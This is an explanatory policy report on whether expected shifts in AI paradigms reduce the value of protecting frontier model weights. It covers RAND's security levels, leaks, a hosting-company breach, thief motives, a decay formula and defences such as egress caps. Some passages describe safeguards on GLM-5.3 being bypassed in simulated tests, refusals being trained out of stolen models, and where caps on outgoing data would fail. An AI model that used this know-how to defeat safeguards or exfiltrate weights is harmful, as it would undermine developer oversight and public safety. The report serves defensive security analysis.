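# How Forecasts of the Next AI Paradigm Bear on Protecting Frontier Model Weights

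## Model weights, AI paradigms and the question

Model weights are the numbers that an AI system learns during training. Today's general-purpose systems, such as ChatGPT and Claude, run on neural networks, which are programs made of many layers of simple processing nodes. Each connection between nodes has a strength, called a weight. During training, the network processes examples, and an algorithm measures its mistakes and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them. This method is called deep learning. The resulting abilities are stored in the weights rather than written by hand, and anyone who has the weights and enough computer chips can run the model and alter it.

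Developers of the strongest models mostly keep the weights secret, which costs money and slows research, and security specialists in government now worry that foreign states will steal them. The value of this secrecy depends partly on where AI research goes next. If the best systems of the coming years are larger descendants of today's models, a stolen model will lose its advantage only at the pace of ordinary progress. If a different kind of system takes over, the stolen model may become obsolete sooner, unless it helps its holder build the new kind.

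### One file in place of a training run

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The first stage, pre-training, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can check. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs for two 2023 models of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

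All this spending produces what *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier AI (models at or near the highest capability existing at the time), calls "a single computer file". The file is large, probably terabytes in GPT-4's case, but copying it costs next to nothing and leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. To use the file, a thief also needs computing power and the architecture, which is the plan of how the nodes connect. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power costs less than half a cent for about 750 words of text, and a skilled thief might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. *Certified Safe* therefore describes access to the weights as "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself".

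The equivalence holds only for the existing model. A thief cannot learn from the file how to train a successor, because it does not contain the training data, the code or most of the algorithmic insights (the techniques and design know-how behind the model).

RAND gave two reasons for guarding the weights in particular. First, they bring together everything that is hard to assemble: the data, the computing power and the improvements in method. Second, they are easier to protect than the rest. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many colleagues need to know it to do their jobs. Much training data comes from public sources anyway. The weights are a file of several terabytes, which is harder to smuggle out unseen, and most people who use a model never need to read them because they can send it questions through an interface that doesn't expose them.

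### Theft, leaks and release

Developers also release some weights by choice. Some companies let nobody outside use a model, others offer it through an app or let programmers send it requests from their own software, and others publish the weights for anyone to download. Models whose weights are published, such as Meta's Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, are called open-weight. People often loosely call them "open source", although most developers hold back the training code and data.

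Publishing a model's weights lets researchers examine it, small companies adapt it to a minority language or to legal drafting, and users run it on their own machines without sending private data to anyone. But the same access lets users remove the safeguards through further training, and the developer can never recall the copies. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers think China's embrace of open weights is closing its capability gap with the United States.

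Theft gives someone the same kind of file as publication does, but under different conditions. A developer who publishes can test a model first and withhold it if it is dangerous, and theft removes that choice. The likeliest target is a closed model, which on average is more capable than an open one. The thief can also remove the safeguards without the legal, commercial or reputational worries that restrain a company. Publication gives everyone the model at once, including defenders, whereas a thief can keep it private. RAND noted that once a developer has published the weights, securing any particular copy has no further value.

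A rival can also imitate a model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on another model's outputs, which gives the new model some of the original's abilities. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), US agencies said in September that six China-based firms had used large distillation campaigns to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Securing the weights does not prevent this, because the imitator trains on the model's answers to queries.

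### Which attackers protection should stop

In 2024, RAND defined five security levels for model weights, after interviewing about 30 experts and listing 38 methods of attack, from stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-in. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random. Level 2 should stop professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort. Level 3 should also stop criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees. Level 4 should withstand most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups, of the kind they can mount more than 100 times a year. Level 5 should withstand the few operations that the most capable states give top priority, and RAND judged at the time that nobody could yet achieve it.

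Protecting weights becomes much more expensive at higher security levels. RAND's benchmark calls for two independent layers of security at Level 3 and eight at Level 5, which also requires keeping all weights not in production use on a network with no outside connection. Experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the highest. Some thought Level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a determined great power. If the second group is right, even very expensive protection leaves the most dangerous thieves a way in.

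### The record so far

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. Weights have leaked, however. RAND cited Meta's LLaMA, which leaked irreversibly in 2023, when it was among the strongest models. It also cited a more debatable case involving a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

In October 2026, criminals came closer to frontier model weights when they broke into Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that, for a limited set of accounts, the intrusion affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". Yang (2026), in the Chinese news report *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, describes the incomplete models more exactly as unfinished model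 weights belonging to a few customers. The intruders therefore reached weights, but these were unfinished and held by a hosting company, not the weights of a frontier developer's flagship model.

The intruders may not have cared much about the weights. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, attributes the first attack to a financially motivated gang and describes the breaches as part of a wave of "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal access to AI models and resell it while the victim pays the computing bill. A working password is more useful to these criminals than a file of weights, because the file comes without chips to run it on. In the second breach, the attackers got in through an outside cloud provider. A developer's own defences do not help much if a less guarded copy of the weights is stored on another company's computers.

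The nearly clean record is not very reassuring where states are concerned. RAND observed that most intrusions by advanced groups go on for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the public never hears of the great majority of top-level state operations. A government could also use stolen weights without revealing that it had them. The record does suggest that no thief has yet published the weights of a leading closed model online, because people would have noticed.

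Specialists still worry about protecting model weights. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank what the field should do. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets ranked first in importance, and tamper-proof hardware for holding weights ranked eighth. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that could profit from its recommendations. The ranking is also evidence of concern about theft, not evidence that thefts have occurred.

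### What counts as a new paradigm

A paradigm is a shared way of building AI systems. People use the word for changes of very different sizes, so it helps to rank them from smallest to largest.

The lowest rung is a new training recipe. The standard example is the turn to "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1. Developers began to reward models for reaching answers that a program could verify, mainly in mathematics and coding, and let them write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. The gains were large, and by July 2025 such systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But the underlying networks were of a familiar kind, and the new training started from pre-trained weights. Someone who had a good set of older weights and knew the recipe could have applied it to them.

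A new architecture within deep learning is a bigger step. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network design with an "attention" mechanism that lets the model identify which parts of a text bear on which others. Many earlier language systems read a sentence word by word and kept a running summary. The transformer markedly improved translation, then image and speech recognition, and most leading models now use it. A weight has meaning only at its place in a particular network, so nobody can expect weights from one design to work in another. But the broader method of using large datasets and powerful chips to adjust weights gradually stayed the same.

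The largest change would be a move from deep learning to systems that get their abilities by some means other than training a large neural network. The nearest precedent is the rise of deep learning, which overtook programs built on hand-written rules and symbols. Nobody knows what another change of that size would look like, or how useful the old weights would be afterwards.

Two people can therefore agree that "a new paradigm is coming" and still be making quite different forecasts. Continuity means that the most capable systems continue to be scaled-up deep learning models like today's, even if training recipes keep changing. Displacement means that a different kind of system overtakes them, as a leap beyond deep learning would. A new architecture is harder to classify because it can replace the old weights while still using most of the same chips and much of the same expertise. A forecast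 is hard to use for security decisions if it doesn't specify whether it means a new training recipe, a new architecture or a leap beyond deep learning.

### What protection adds

The marginal value of protecting model weights comes from denying attackers what they could not get another way. Work by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues in 2024 made this comparison standard in the debate over open models. They argued that the risk of publishing a model should be compared with what people could already do with existing technology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the same test and calls it marginal risk.

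The same reasoning applies to theft. In an invented example, a stolen frontier model would help a criminal gang find 100 exploitable software flaws in a month, and the best free model would help it find 80, so the theft adds 20. If free models reach 100 half a year later, the stolen one adds nothing from then on, though the harm from those six months remains. The real gap has to be measured. The *Safety Report* estimated that leading closed models were less than a year ahead of open ones on prominent tests.

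The baseline also differs between attackers. A gang without a data centre can download a free model or hijack somebody's account. A large state may be able to train or distil its own strong model, in which case theft would mainly save it time and money rather than give it a capability it couldn't otherwise get. The security also has to work against the attacker in question. A Level 3 system may be excellent value against criminals but hardly slow the intelligence service its owner is most worried about.

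By this method, each new open model can look acceptable if it adds only a little risk to what was already available, but after a dozen releases the total risk may have risen a good deal. The *Safety Report* makes this point about releases, and it also applies to security decisions. A company that decides each year that its latest model is barely ahead of the open ones, and so spends less on security, may be poorly protected in a year when the gap is wide.

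### The question

Nobody knows whether the next generation of leading AI systems will be built like today's or on a different approach. Given that uncertainty, how much money and research speed should companies and governments give up to keep the weights of today's strongest models from being stolen, and how readily should they publish those weights?

People tend to give one of two simple answers about how much protection model weights need. Some say the weights will soon be worthless because free models will catch up and a new kind of system will arrive. Others say the weights are the "crown jewels", a phrase RAND itself used, and deserve the protection a state gives its most closely held secrets. People who give the first answer rarely say how soon, and a thief can do a great deal of harm with the weights in a year.

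## What stolen or released weights are good for

How long a stolen model stays useful depends on what its holder wants to do with it. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Rodriguez and Harris (2024) raise the usual objection, asking Nevo, whose team at RAND wrote the 2024 security report, whether the next generation of models will soon surpass a stolen one.

Nevo answered that it depends on the use. If the worry is which country has the best models for its economy, it matters that newer models surpass the stolen one, although the theft might still put the thief years ahead of where it would have been. He worried more about somebody using a model to do something terrible. If tests show that a model makes such an act possible, the danger remains even if the developer has a more capable model a few months later.

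He separates two kinds of use. A relative use is valuable only while the model is ahead of what others have. For instance, a trading firm with the second-best forecasting model tends to lose money to the firm with the best one. An absolute use depends only on what the model can do. If a model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen, its guidance works just as well after a better model comes out.

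The test of marginal risk applies to absolute uses too. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, stealing the original model's weights adds no further danger, so there is no longer any point in guarding them, even though the ability itself is still dangerous.

### Selling access or the file

A thief could run a stolen model and sell access to it. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a list of motives he says he wrote hastily, Banerjee doubts this would be profitable, because serving the public takes many chips and a state such as Russia has too few to match OpenAI's prices. A stolen model that its owner hadn't yet released might attract customers at first if it was better value than anything on sale. But Banerjee expects the owner would then release its best model and undercut the thief, unless corporate bureaucracy prevented this.

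Selling public access to a stolen model makes the thief easier to catch. A developer can train its model to give a particular response to a secret passphrase, then try the passphrase on any service it suspects of running a stolen copy.

A thief needs no chips to sell the file itself. Banerjee imagines another government paying $100 million or more for it, but he doubts it would be worth that much. If free models are only a couple of months behind, the buyer gets little for its money. The buyer would also have the same trouble as the thief in selling access or learning from the weights how to build a better model. He assumes only countries racing to build the most advanced AI would be interested.

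His argument is strongest for customers who could buy from the developer. People who want a model without safeguards can't, so a small illegal trade might survive where an open one would fail. But its sellers would be competing with free models whose safeguards anyone can remove, so a better free model would quickly push down their prices too.

### Economic and military competition

A government could keep the model and use it in its companies, ministries and armed forces. Most of the gains would be relative to what rivals have. For example, better planning software helps an army less when the opposing army's software is better still.

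For this use, the government would need engineers to connect the model to its own data and tools, and enough chips to run it many times over, as well as the weights. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough figure that AI companies use their models with about 10,000 times the computing power available to ordinary users, so they can do much more with the same model. A state that steals the weights but has few data centres would get only part of what the developer gets.

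Nevo's "years of advantage" also looks like an overestimate now. A country that cannot build a strong model can download one, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open-weight models about four months behind the closed frontier on average. Stealing a closed frontier model would therefore gain such a country about four months, plus any capabilities that no open-weight model has.

Some government uses depend on how capable a model is, rather than on how it compares with other countries' models. A state that wants to read its citizens' messages needs a model good enough for the job, and it makes no difference to the citizens that another country has a better one.

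### Reading the design out of the model

A rival developer might want the weights in order to learn how to build such a model, but Banerjee thinks they reveal little beyond the architecture.

He allows for two exceptions. A developer might have trained the model on internal company documents, or let it keep learning while staff used it. Either could have put some trade secrets in the weights, and a thief might extract them by questioning the model. One reader of his post doubted this because current models can't describe most of the techniques used to train them. The same reader thought a thief might work out some of the training data, and that a file saved with parts of its program code could reveal more of the design.

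To benefit from any of this, a thief needs skilled engineers and enough computing power to train its own model. A design trick is also worth little once competitors know it or have found a better one. Banerjee adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably also stolen many of the research secrets, which would be more informative than the weights.

### Speeding up AI research

Banerjee doubts the research value of weights, with one large exception for models that can do research themselves. A thief who learns little by studying such a model may still gain a great deal by using it. In his hypothetical example, OpenAI has a model called GPT-8 that it uses only internally, and its AI research goes five times as fast as a result. A country that stole GPT-8 could speed up its own research in the same way, and a lagging country might overtake the leader.

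Models already do a good deal of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) measures how much the company's own researchers rely on agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed without human intervention 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over the period, so part of the rise may come from researchers choosing better what to delegate.

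The agents' abilities are uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed also criticised the agents' judgment. They said that people had come up with the ideas they examined behind the recent model GPT-6 Astra, but that the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

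None of these figures measures how much faster AI research goes as a whole. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data. It found that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. However, METR did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

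A model that speeds up research is most worth stealing before its developer releases it, when theft is the only way for outsiders to get it. After release, a rival can pay for access, hijack an account or distil the model from its answers. The strongest research models are likely to stay unreleased for at least a while. Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when the data include models the company had not released.

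Research gains from a stolen model can also outlast its lead. Suppose a thief uses the model for six months to build a better one, and the developer then releases something stronger than the stolen model. The thief still has the model they built and everything they learned while building it.

OpenAI's survey of 101 people gives a rough idea of what such a model is worth to a laboratory. The median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Someone who stole the weights would have more than access.

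But the thief would also need a laboratory. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the company's list prices, and Udinmwen reports up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. At the median rate, a thousand researchers would use $600 million worth in a year of 250 working days. A thief with its own chips would not pay list prices, but it would also need chips for the experiments the agents set up. A criminal gang could not afford to use the weights this way. For a state or a large company that already has researchers and data centres, the weights could be the main thing missing. It would gain less if its own models were already nearly as good, and less than OpenAI does if it lacked OpenAI's tools and experience with agents.

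### Misuse without safeguards

An attacker who holds a model's weights can train away its refusals and, as Nevo noted, run it where the developer can't monitor it. Banerjee gives mass surveillance, bioterrorism and weapons development as examples of what might follow.

The attacker needs chips, somebody who understands machine learning, and whatever else the crime requires. Someone trying to make a biological weapon still has to obtain materials and do laboratory work, whereas an attack on software may need little beyond the model and a computer. A model's abilities therefore turn into harm most directly in cyberattacks, which are also where researchers can most easily test whether an older model remains dangerous.

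Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that the Chinese company Z.ai had trained its model GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws, and was holding back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls. On a test of building exploits (working attacks on software flaws), GLM-5.3 trailed Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it beat both at finding known flaws. Epoch AI placed it six or seven months behind the best closed models across several cyber tests.

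In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3.

A model half a year out of date can still help an attacker, which suggests that hacking is not a relative use. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that Epoch AI used one such model, GLM-5.3, to produce working exploits against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, at about $1,000 of computing each. The whole project cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and building a realistic setting for the attacks. None of the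 companies providing the model blocked the work.

Epoch also spent about $100,000 on attempts to attack Google's Chrome, but they failed. So an older model can be dangerous to one product but not to another, at least with the same effort. Epoch reported a flaw that its attacks on the newest Firefox versions had used, and Mozilla, Firefox's maker, fixed it in the 27 October release. Ament and colleagues don't say whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

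The Firefox result still supports Nevo's argument. The older model broke into the browser even though Mozilla had used a better one to look for flaws.

It also shows when protection helps with an absolute danger. By October anyone could download GLM-5.3, and locking up a closed model would not have stopped any of these attacks. In April, though, Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could already do this kind of work. Anthropic reports that the model produced working exploits in 8 of 18 Firefox test cases and 8 of 21 for Windows. A thief who had taken those weights in April would have had, for a few months, an ability that no free model offered. The benefit of protecting the weights was preventing whatever harm the thief could have done in that time.

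### Publication by the thief

A thief could also put the weights online, which takes no chips and hardly any skill. Banerjee can imagine hackers doing this because they believe AI should be open to everyone. He thinks a government would be unlikely to, because the owner could identify the model and the theft would become a diplomatic embarrassment. He also thinks a group without a state's resources is very unlikely to be able to steal a leading model's weights, unless AI makes attack far easier than defence.

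Publishing the weights would destroy most of their relative value for both the thief and the owner. It would also make their absolute uses available to everyone, including people who could never have stolen them. The harm would depend on how the model compared with the best one already free to download.

Some of the new users would use the model for good, and defenders sometimes need a model that no provider filters. According to ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face hack*, the AI company Hugging Face needed to analyse the records of an attack on its systems, but safety filters on the leading commercial models blocked the request because the records were full of attack code. Its security team kept the records in-house and analysed them on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an earlier open model from Z.ai.

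Defenders also don't need the newest model for such work, so they can do most of it with weights that a developer has chosen to release. During Z.ai's two-week delay, selected security partners could work with GLM-5.3 under controlled conditions, whereas a leak gives defenders no time to prepare.

### Better defences and the cost of running a model

An absolute use is dangerous only while its target remains weak. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders rather than to the public, and those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

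All six Firefox versions that Epoch broke into came out after that clean-up, so fixing several hundred bugs in a month did not make the browser safe from a model that anyone could download. The clean-up may still have made attacks harder, but Epoch's results can't show how GLM-5.3 would have done against the older code.

The defenders' head start also depends on the weights staying secret. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* says that defenders with the best closed systems can act first in the months before free models catch up. If attackers stole a model on the day it was finished, they would have it during those same months. In cyber security, this is a stronger reason to protect weights than the fear that a stolen model will be dangerous forever, because software makers can fix many of the flaws it would exploit. Lasting danger is a greater concern in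 biology, because nobody can send out an update that makes people immune to a new pathogen.

Running costs limit some attackers more than others. RAND estimated a cost of half a cent for about 750 words of text, which can add up because an agent may work for many hours. The Decoder expected Kimi K3, another Chinese open model, to come closer to the frontier than its rivals but to cost much more to run. Cost matters most for uses that need a lot of steady work, such as monitoring a whole population or staffing a research laboratory, and much less when one success is enough. Epoch spent $1,000 on each exploit, less than half of what the median OpenAI researcher's agents use in a day, and Firefox has about 200 million users.

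Smaller models are also bringing the cost down. The programmer jyn argues in *a year to fix security* that almost anyone with some savings can run GLM-5.3-flash, a smaller relative of GLM-5.3, around the clock. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier models' performance within a year. An attacker who can't afford to run a stolen frontier model today may therefore be able to run an equally capable model on a home computer a year later, without stealing anything.

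## How a paradigm forecast changes the value of protection

Ordinary progress erodes a stolen model's advantage even before a new kind of system arrives. How much a forecast of displacement should affect security spending depends on how much of that advantage would be left by then.

This report uses a short formula to state exactly how the value of protection depends on a paradigm forecast. The formula is the report's own simplification, not an established model, and the rates in the examples are only illustrative.

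### Building the formula

The value of protection is how much it reduces the chance of theft, multiplied by the thief's total gain from the model over time. That gain depends on the size of the thief's initial advantage and how long it lasts.

Let Δq be the drop in the chance of theft. If new security measures cut the chance from 20% to 10%, Δq is 0.1. Let h be the thief's initial advantage per year, counting only what the thief could not have done with a free model. Money is the easiest unit for h, but any additive measure of harm will work.

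Ordinary progress shrinks the advantage at the fade rate, δ, so after t years the thief has h · e^(−δt) left. At a fade rate of 0.2, the thief loses 18% of the advantage in the first year. At a fade rate of 2, the loss is 86%. The total advantage over all future years is h/δ. A thief whose advantage fades at 0.2 therefore gains as much as one who keeps the full advantage for five years and then loses all of it.

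Displacement arrives at the rate λ. The chance that no new paradigm has arrived after t years is e^(−λt). With λ = 0.1, the chance of displacement within five years is 39%. With λ = 0.5, it is 39% within one year and 92% within five. When displacement comes, the thief's remaining advantage drops to a share r, the carry-over, and then goes on fading as before. The advantage to expect after t years is therefore

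h · e^(−δt) · [e^(−λt) + r · (1 − e^(−λt))]

The first term in the brackets covers the case in which the new paradigm has not arrived, and the second covers the case in which it has. Multiplied out, the expression becomes

h · [r · e^(−δt) + (1 − r) · e^(−(δ+λ)t)]

A quantity that starts at 1 and shrinks at a constant rate a adds up to 1/a over all time. Applying that to both terms and multiplying by Δq gives the value of protection:

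V = Δq · h · [r/δ + (1 − r)/(δ + λ)]

The bracketed term is the stolen model's effective life in years, meaning how long the thief would have to keep the full initial advantage to gain the same total. The part of the advantage that survives displacement is eroded only by ordinary progress, so its denominator is δ alone. The rest is exposed to both ordinary progress and displacement, so its denominator is the sum of their rates.

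Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb built a widely used model of security spending on the same idea in 2002. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) describes the benefit of spending in their model as the reduction in the expected loss from a breach. Gordon and Loeb treated the damage from a breach as a fixed sum. For model weights, that sum is h times the effective life, and a paradigm forecast enters the calculation through it.

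### Fast and slow fading

The effect of the forecast is clearest when displacement would wipe out the advantage completely, so that r = 0 and the effective life is simply 1/(δ + λ). In years, it comes to:

| | No displacement | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast fade (δ = 2) | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Slow fade (δ = 0.2) | 5.0 | 3.3 | 1.4 |

In the fast case, even a forecast of a 92% chance of displacement within five years reduces the value of protection by only a fifth, because most of the advantage is gone within months, before a new paradigm has had much time to arrive. In the slow case, the same forecast reduces the value by more than two thirds.

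With r = 0, displacement halves the value of protection when λ equals δ. For a model that fades at 0.2 per year, this happens when the average wait for the new paradigm is five years, which many people would find believable. For a model that fades at 2 per year, the wait would have to average six months.

If free models catch up with frontier models within months, the prospect of a new kind of system adds almost nothing to the case that frontier weights will soon be worthless. Anyone who rests that case on the new system has to believe that the weights would otherwise keep their advantage for years.

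Suppose h is $1 billion a year and extra security cuts the chance of theft from 20% to 10%. With slow fading, that security is worth $500 million if no displacement is coming and $143 million if λ = 0.5. With fast fading, it is worth $50 million if no displacement is coming and $40 million if λ = 0.5.

Gordon and Loeb also found that, for the two families of curves they studied relating spending to the chance of a breach, the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. If the chance of theft is 20% before any spending, displacement with λ = 0.5 lowers this limit from about $370 million to $105 million in the slow case, but only from $37 million to $29 million in the fast case. A company might spend much less than the limit because it may not count the harm a thief would do to other people.

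One model can also have several fade rates, because its uses lose value at different speeds. Anyone using the formula should work out V for each important use and each likely thief, then add the results without counting the same theft twice.

### When the old model helps to build the new kind

The thief may keep some advantage after a new paradigm displaces the current one. The stolen weights might be of some use in a new kind of system, or the thief might use the stolen model for research and programming while building one. With slow fading and λ = 0.5, the effective life is 3.2 years if half of the remaining advantage carries over, compared with 1.4 years if none does.

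When r = 1, the displacement rate drops out of the formula, so the effective life is 5.0 years whatever the forecast. If r is greater than 1, the arrival of a new paradigm increases the thief's advantage. At r = 1.5, the effective life rises to 6.8 years, longer than it would be without displacement.

A value above 1 is possible because h measures an advantage over what the thief could have done otherwise. Suppose a country is a year behind in building today's models and steals one that is good at AI research. While everyone is scaling up the same kind of system, the theft closes some of the gap. If the field then moves to a new kind of system, where established developers have less of a head start, the same research help might put the country in the lead. Someone who expects displacement soon, and expects today's models to do much of the research that leads to it, should therefore want more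 protection for those models' weights.

The sign of the effect depends only on whether r is below or above 1. Its size, as a share of the value without displacement, is (1 − r) · λ/(δ + λ). A sceptic who says that a new paradigm is coming has made a claim about λ but still needs to make one about r.

### Where the formula fails

The formula suits relative uses, which are valuable only while the thief is ahead of others. For absolute uses, such as help with making a pathogen, displacement may change nothing unless it also brings better defences or free models with the same ability. Some harms also happen all at once. If a thief could do the worst damage in the first month, the estimate should include that damage as a lump sum, because no fade rate or displacement rate reduces it much.

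Another weakness of the formula is that it assumes constant rates. This allows displacement to arrive the day after the theft, but a new kind of system would probably take time to develop and build at scale. Suppose displacement cannot arrive for two years and then arrives at a rate of 0.5. With r = 0, the effective life in the slow case is 2.6 years instead of 1.4. In the fast case it is 0.50 years, the same to two decimal places as with no displacement.

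An advantage may also keep its full value until a developer publishes an equally good model, then lose it all at once. Displacement still reduces the value of a long-lasting advantage much more than that of a short one. At λ = 0.5, displacement takes 12% off the value if the equally good model is published after six months, compared with 20% under smooth fast fading. If it is published after five years, displacement takes off 63%, compared with 71% under smooth slow fading.

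A more serious problem is that the fade rate may change at displacement. In the formula, the surviving advantage keeps fading at the old rate, but a thief who gets an early start on a new kind of system might keep that lead for years. In the fast case with λ = 0.5 and r = 0.5, if the advantage that survives displacement fades at 0.2 instead of 2, the effective life is 0.90 years, compared with 0.50 if no displacement were coming. So although the forecast generally hardly matters when models go stale quickly, it can matter a good deal if a briefly useful model gives its thief a lasting lead in the next paradigm.

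The initial advantage, h, may also change. A thief who keeps adding chips can get more out of the same file each year, which works like a lower fade rate. And if scaled-up deep learning continues, each new generation of models may be worth more to steal than the last, so a calculation for today's file will be of little use for next year's.

### One file and standing protection

A company that builds a secure data centre and vets its staff will use both to guard next year's model too. Its standing protection, meaning its lasting ability to secure whichever model matters, is worth the sum of the values for all the models it will guard:

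W = V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₙ

Each term has its own Δq, h and rates. Percia David, Mermoud and Gilliard (2021), in *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies*, similarly extended Gordon and Loeb's model by adding up the net benefit of security over many periods. They argued that a disruptive technology could lower the best level of spending, but they meant a better tool for defenders, software that spots unusual network behaviour. A new AI paradigm changes what defenders have to guard, so the sum over periods is the useful part of their model here.

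Suppose a company produces one frontier model a year for five years, with the same h each time and fast fading. Each file has an effective life of half a year, so the five together total 2.5 years. Now suppose a new kind of system takes over after two years, and the company's last three models are of that kind. If the company's defences work equally well on those three, standing protection is still worth about 2.5. If the defences work half as well, the total falls to 1.75, and if they don't work at all, it falls to 1.0.

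The later models count for more if h grows. If h doubles with every model, the five models together provide 15.5 years of the first model's advantage, and the last three account for 90% of that. If the defences failed on the new kind of system, only 1.5 years would remain. In that case, how long today's weights stay useful matters much less than whether the company can protect the models that follow.

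Two predictions give reason to expect h to grow. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for reaching the highest of RAND's five security levels, argues that frontier models are becoming more valuable for automating research inside the company than for serving customers. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic considered it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. Neither prediction depends on the models' architecture, and a new kind of system that was better at research would also be worth more to a thief.

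Adding up the values overstates the total somewhat, because a thief who already holds last year's model gains less from stealing this year's. Each h should therefore include only what the latest theft adds. Money spent on models five years away should also be discounted somewhat, if only because the company may not exist by then.

Standing protection is also slow to build. Thiergart and colleagues focus on buildings, hardware and staff that a company must plan years ahead and that "cannot be retrofitted on short notice". The non-profit task force behind the standard wants leading developers to be able to reach the top level by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the same level. This work will mostly protect models that nobody has trained yet, so its value depends little on what happens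 to the current weights file.

### Which defences would work on a new kind of system

Many defences don't depend on what the weights file contains. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied more than 100 security controls. One requires two people to approve access to the weights, and another lets only approved programs run on staff computers. Anthropic took many of the controls from established practice at other security-conscious organisations. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues adds vetting in five tiers, guarded buildings with double-door entrances, and inspections of hardware for tampering. All of these would protect a future system as well as they protect a transformer, as long as its developers still kept it on computers in a building.

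Limits on outgoing data are more fragile. A frontier model's weights are very large and its answers are small by comparison, so a company can cap the rate at which data leaves its secure computers, letting the answers through but making it very slow to copy the weights. The cap works whatever method the attacker uses because, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes if only 10 gigabytes leave the data centre.

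Under a hypothetical cap of 10 gigabytes a day on outgoing data, a thief would need 200 days to steal a 2-terabyte model and would have to go unnoticed throughout. Stealing a new kind of system that fitted into 20 gigabytes would take two days. Thiergart and colleagues say that their cap assumes models are much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and that developers will need other controls if that stops being true.

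Defenders could tighten the cap to some extent. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* notes that text compresses far better than weights do, and suggests having the most capable model send only very short answers to a weaker model, which then writes the full text. This would help protect a moderately smaller model, but would do little for one whose weights are no larger than a day's output.

A new paradigm could also set back security built into chips. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that decrypt weights only inside the chip and block access from the host computer. Chipmakers need years to develop such features, and that work might have to start again if the new kind of system ran best on different chips. The new system could then be its developer's most valuable asset while its hardware was still poorly protected.

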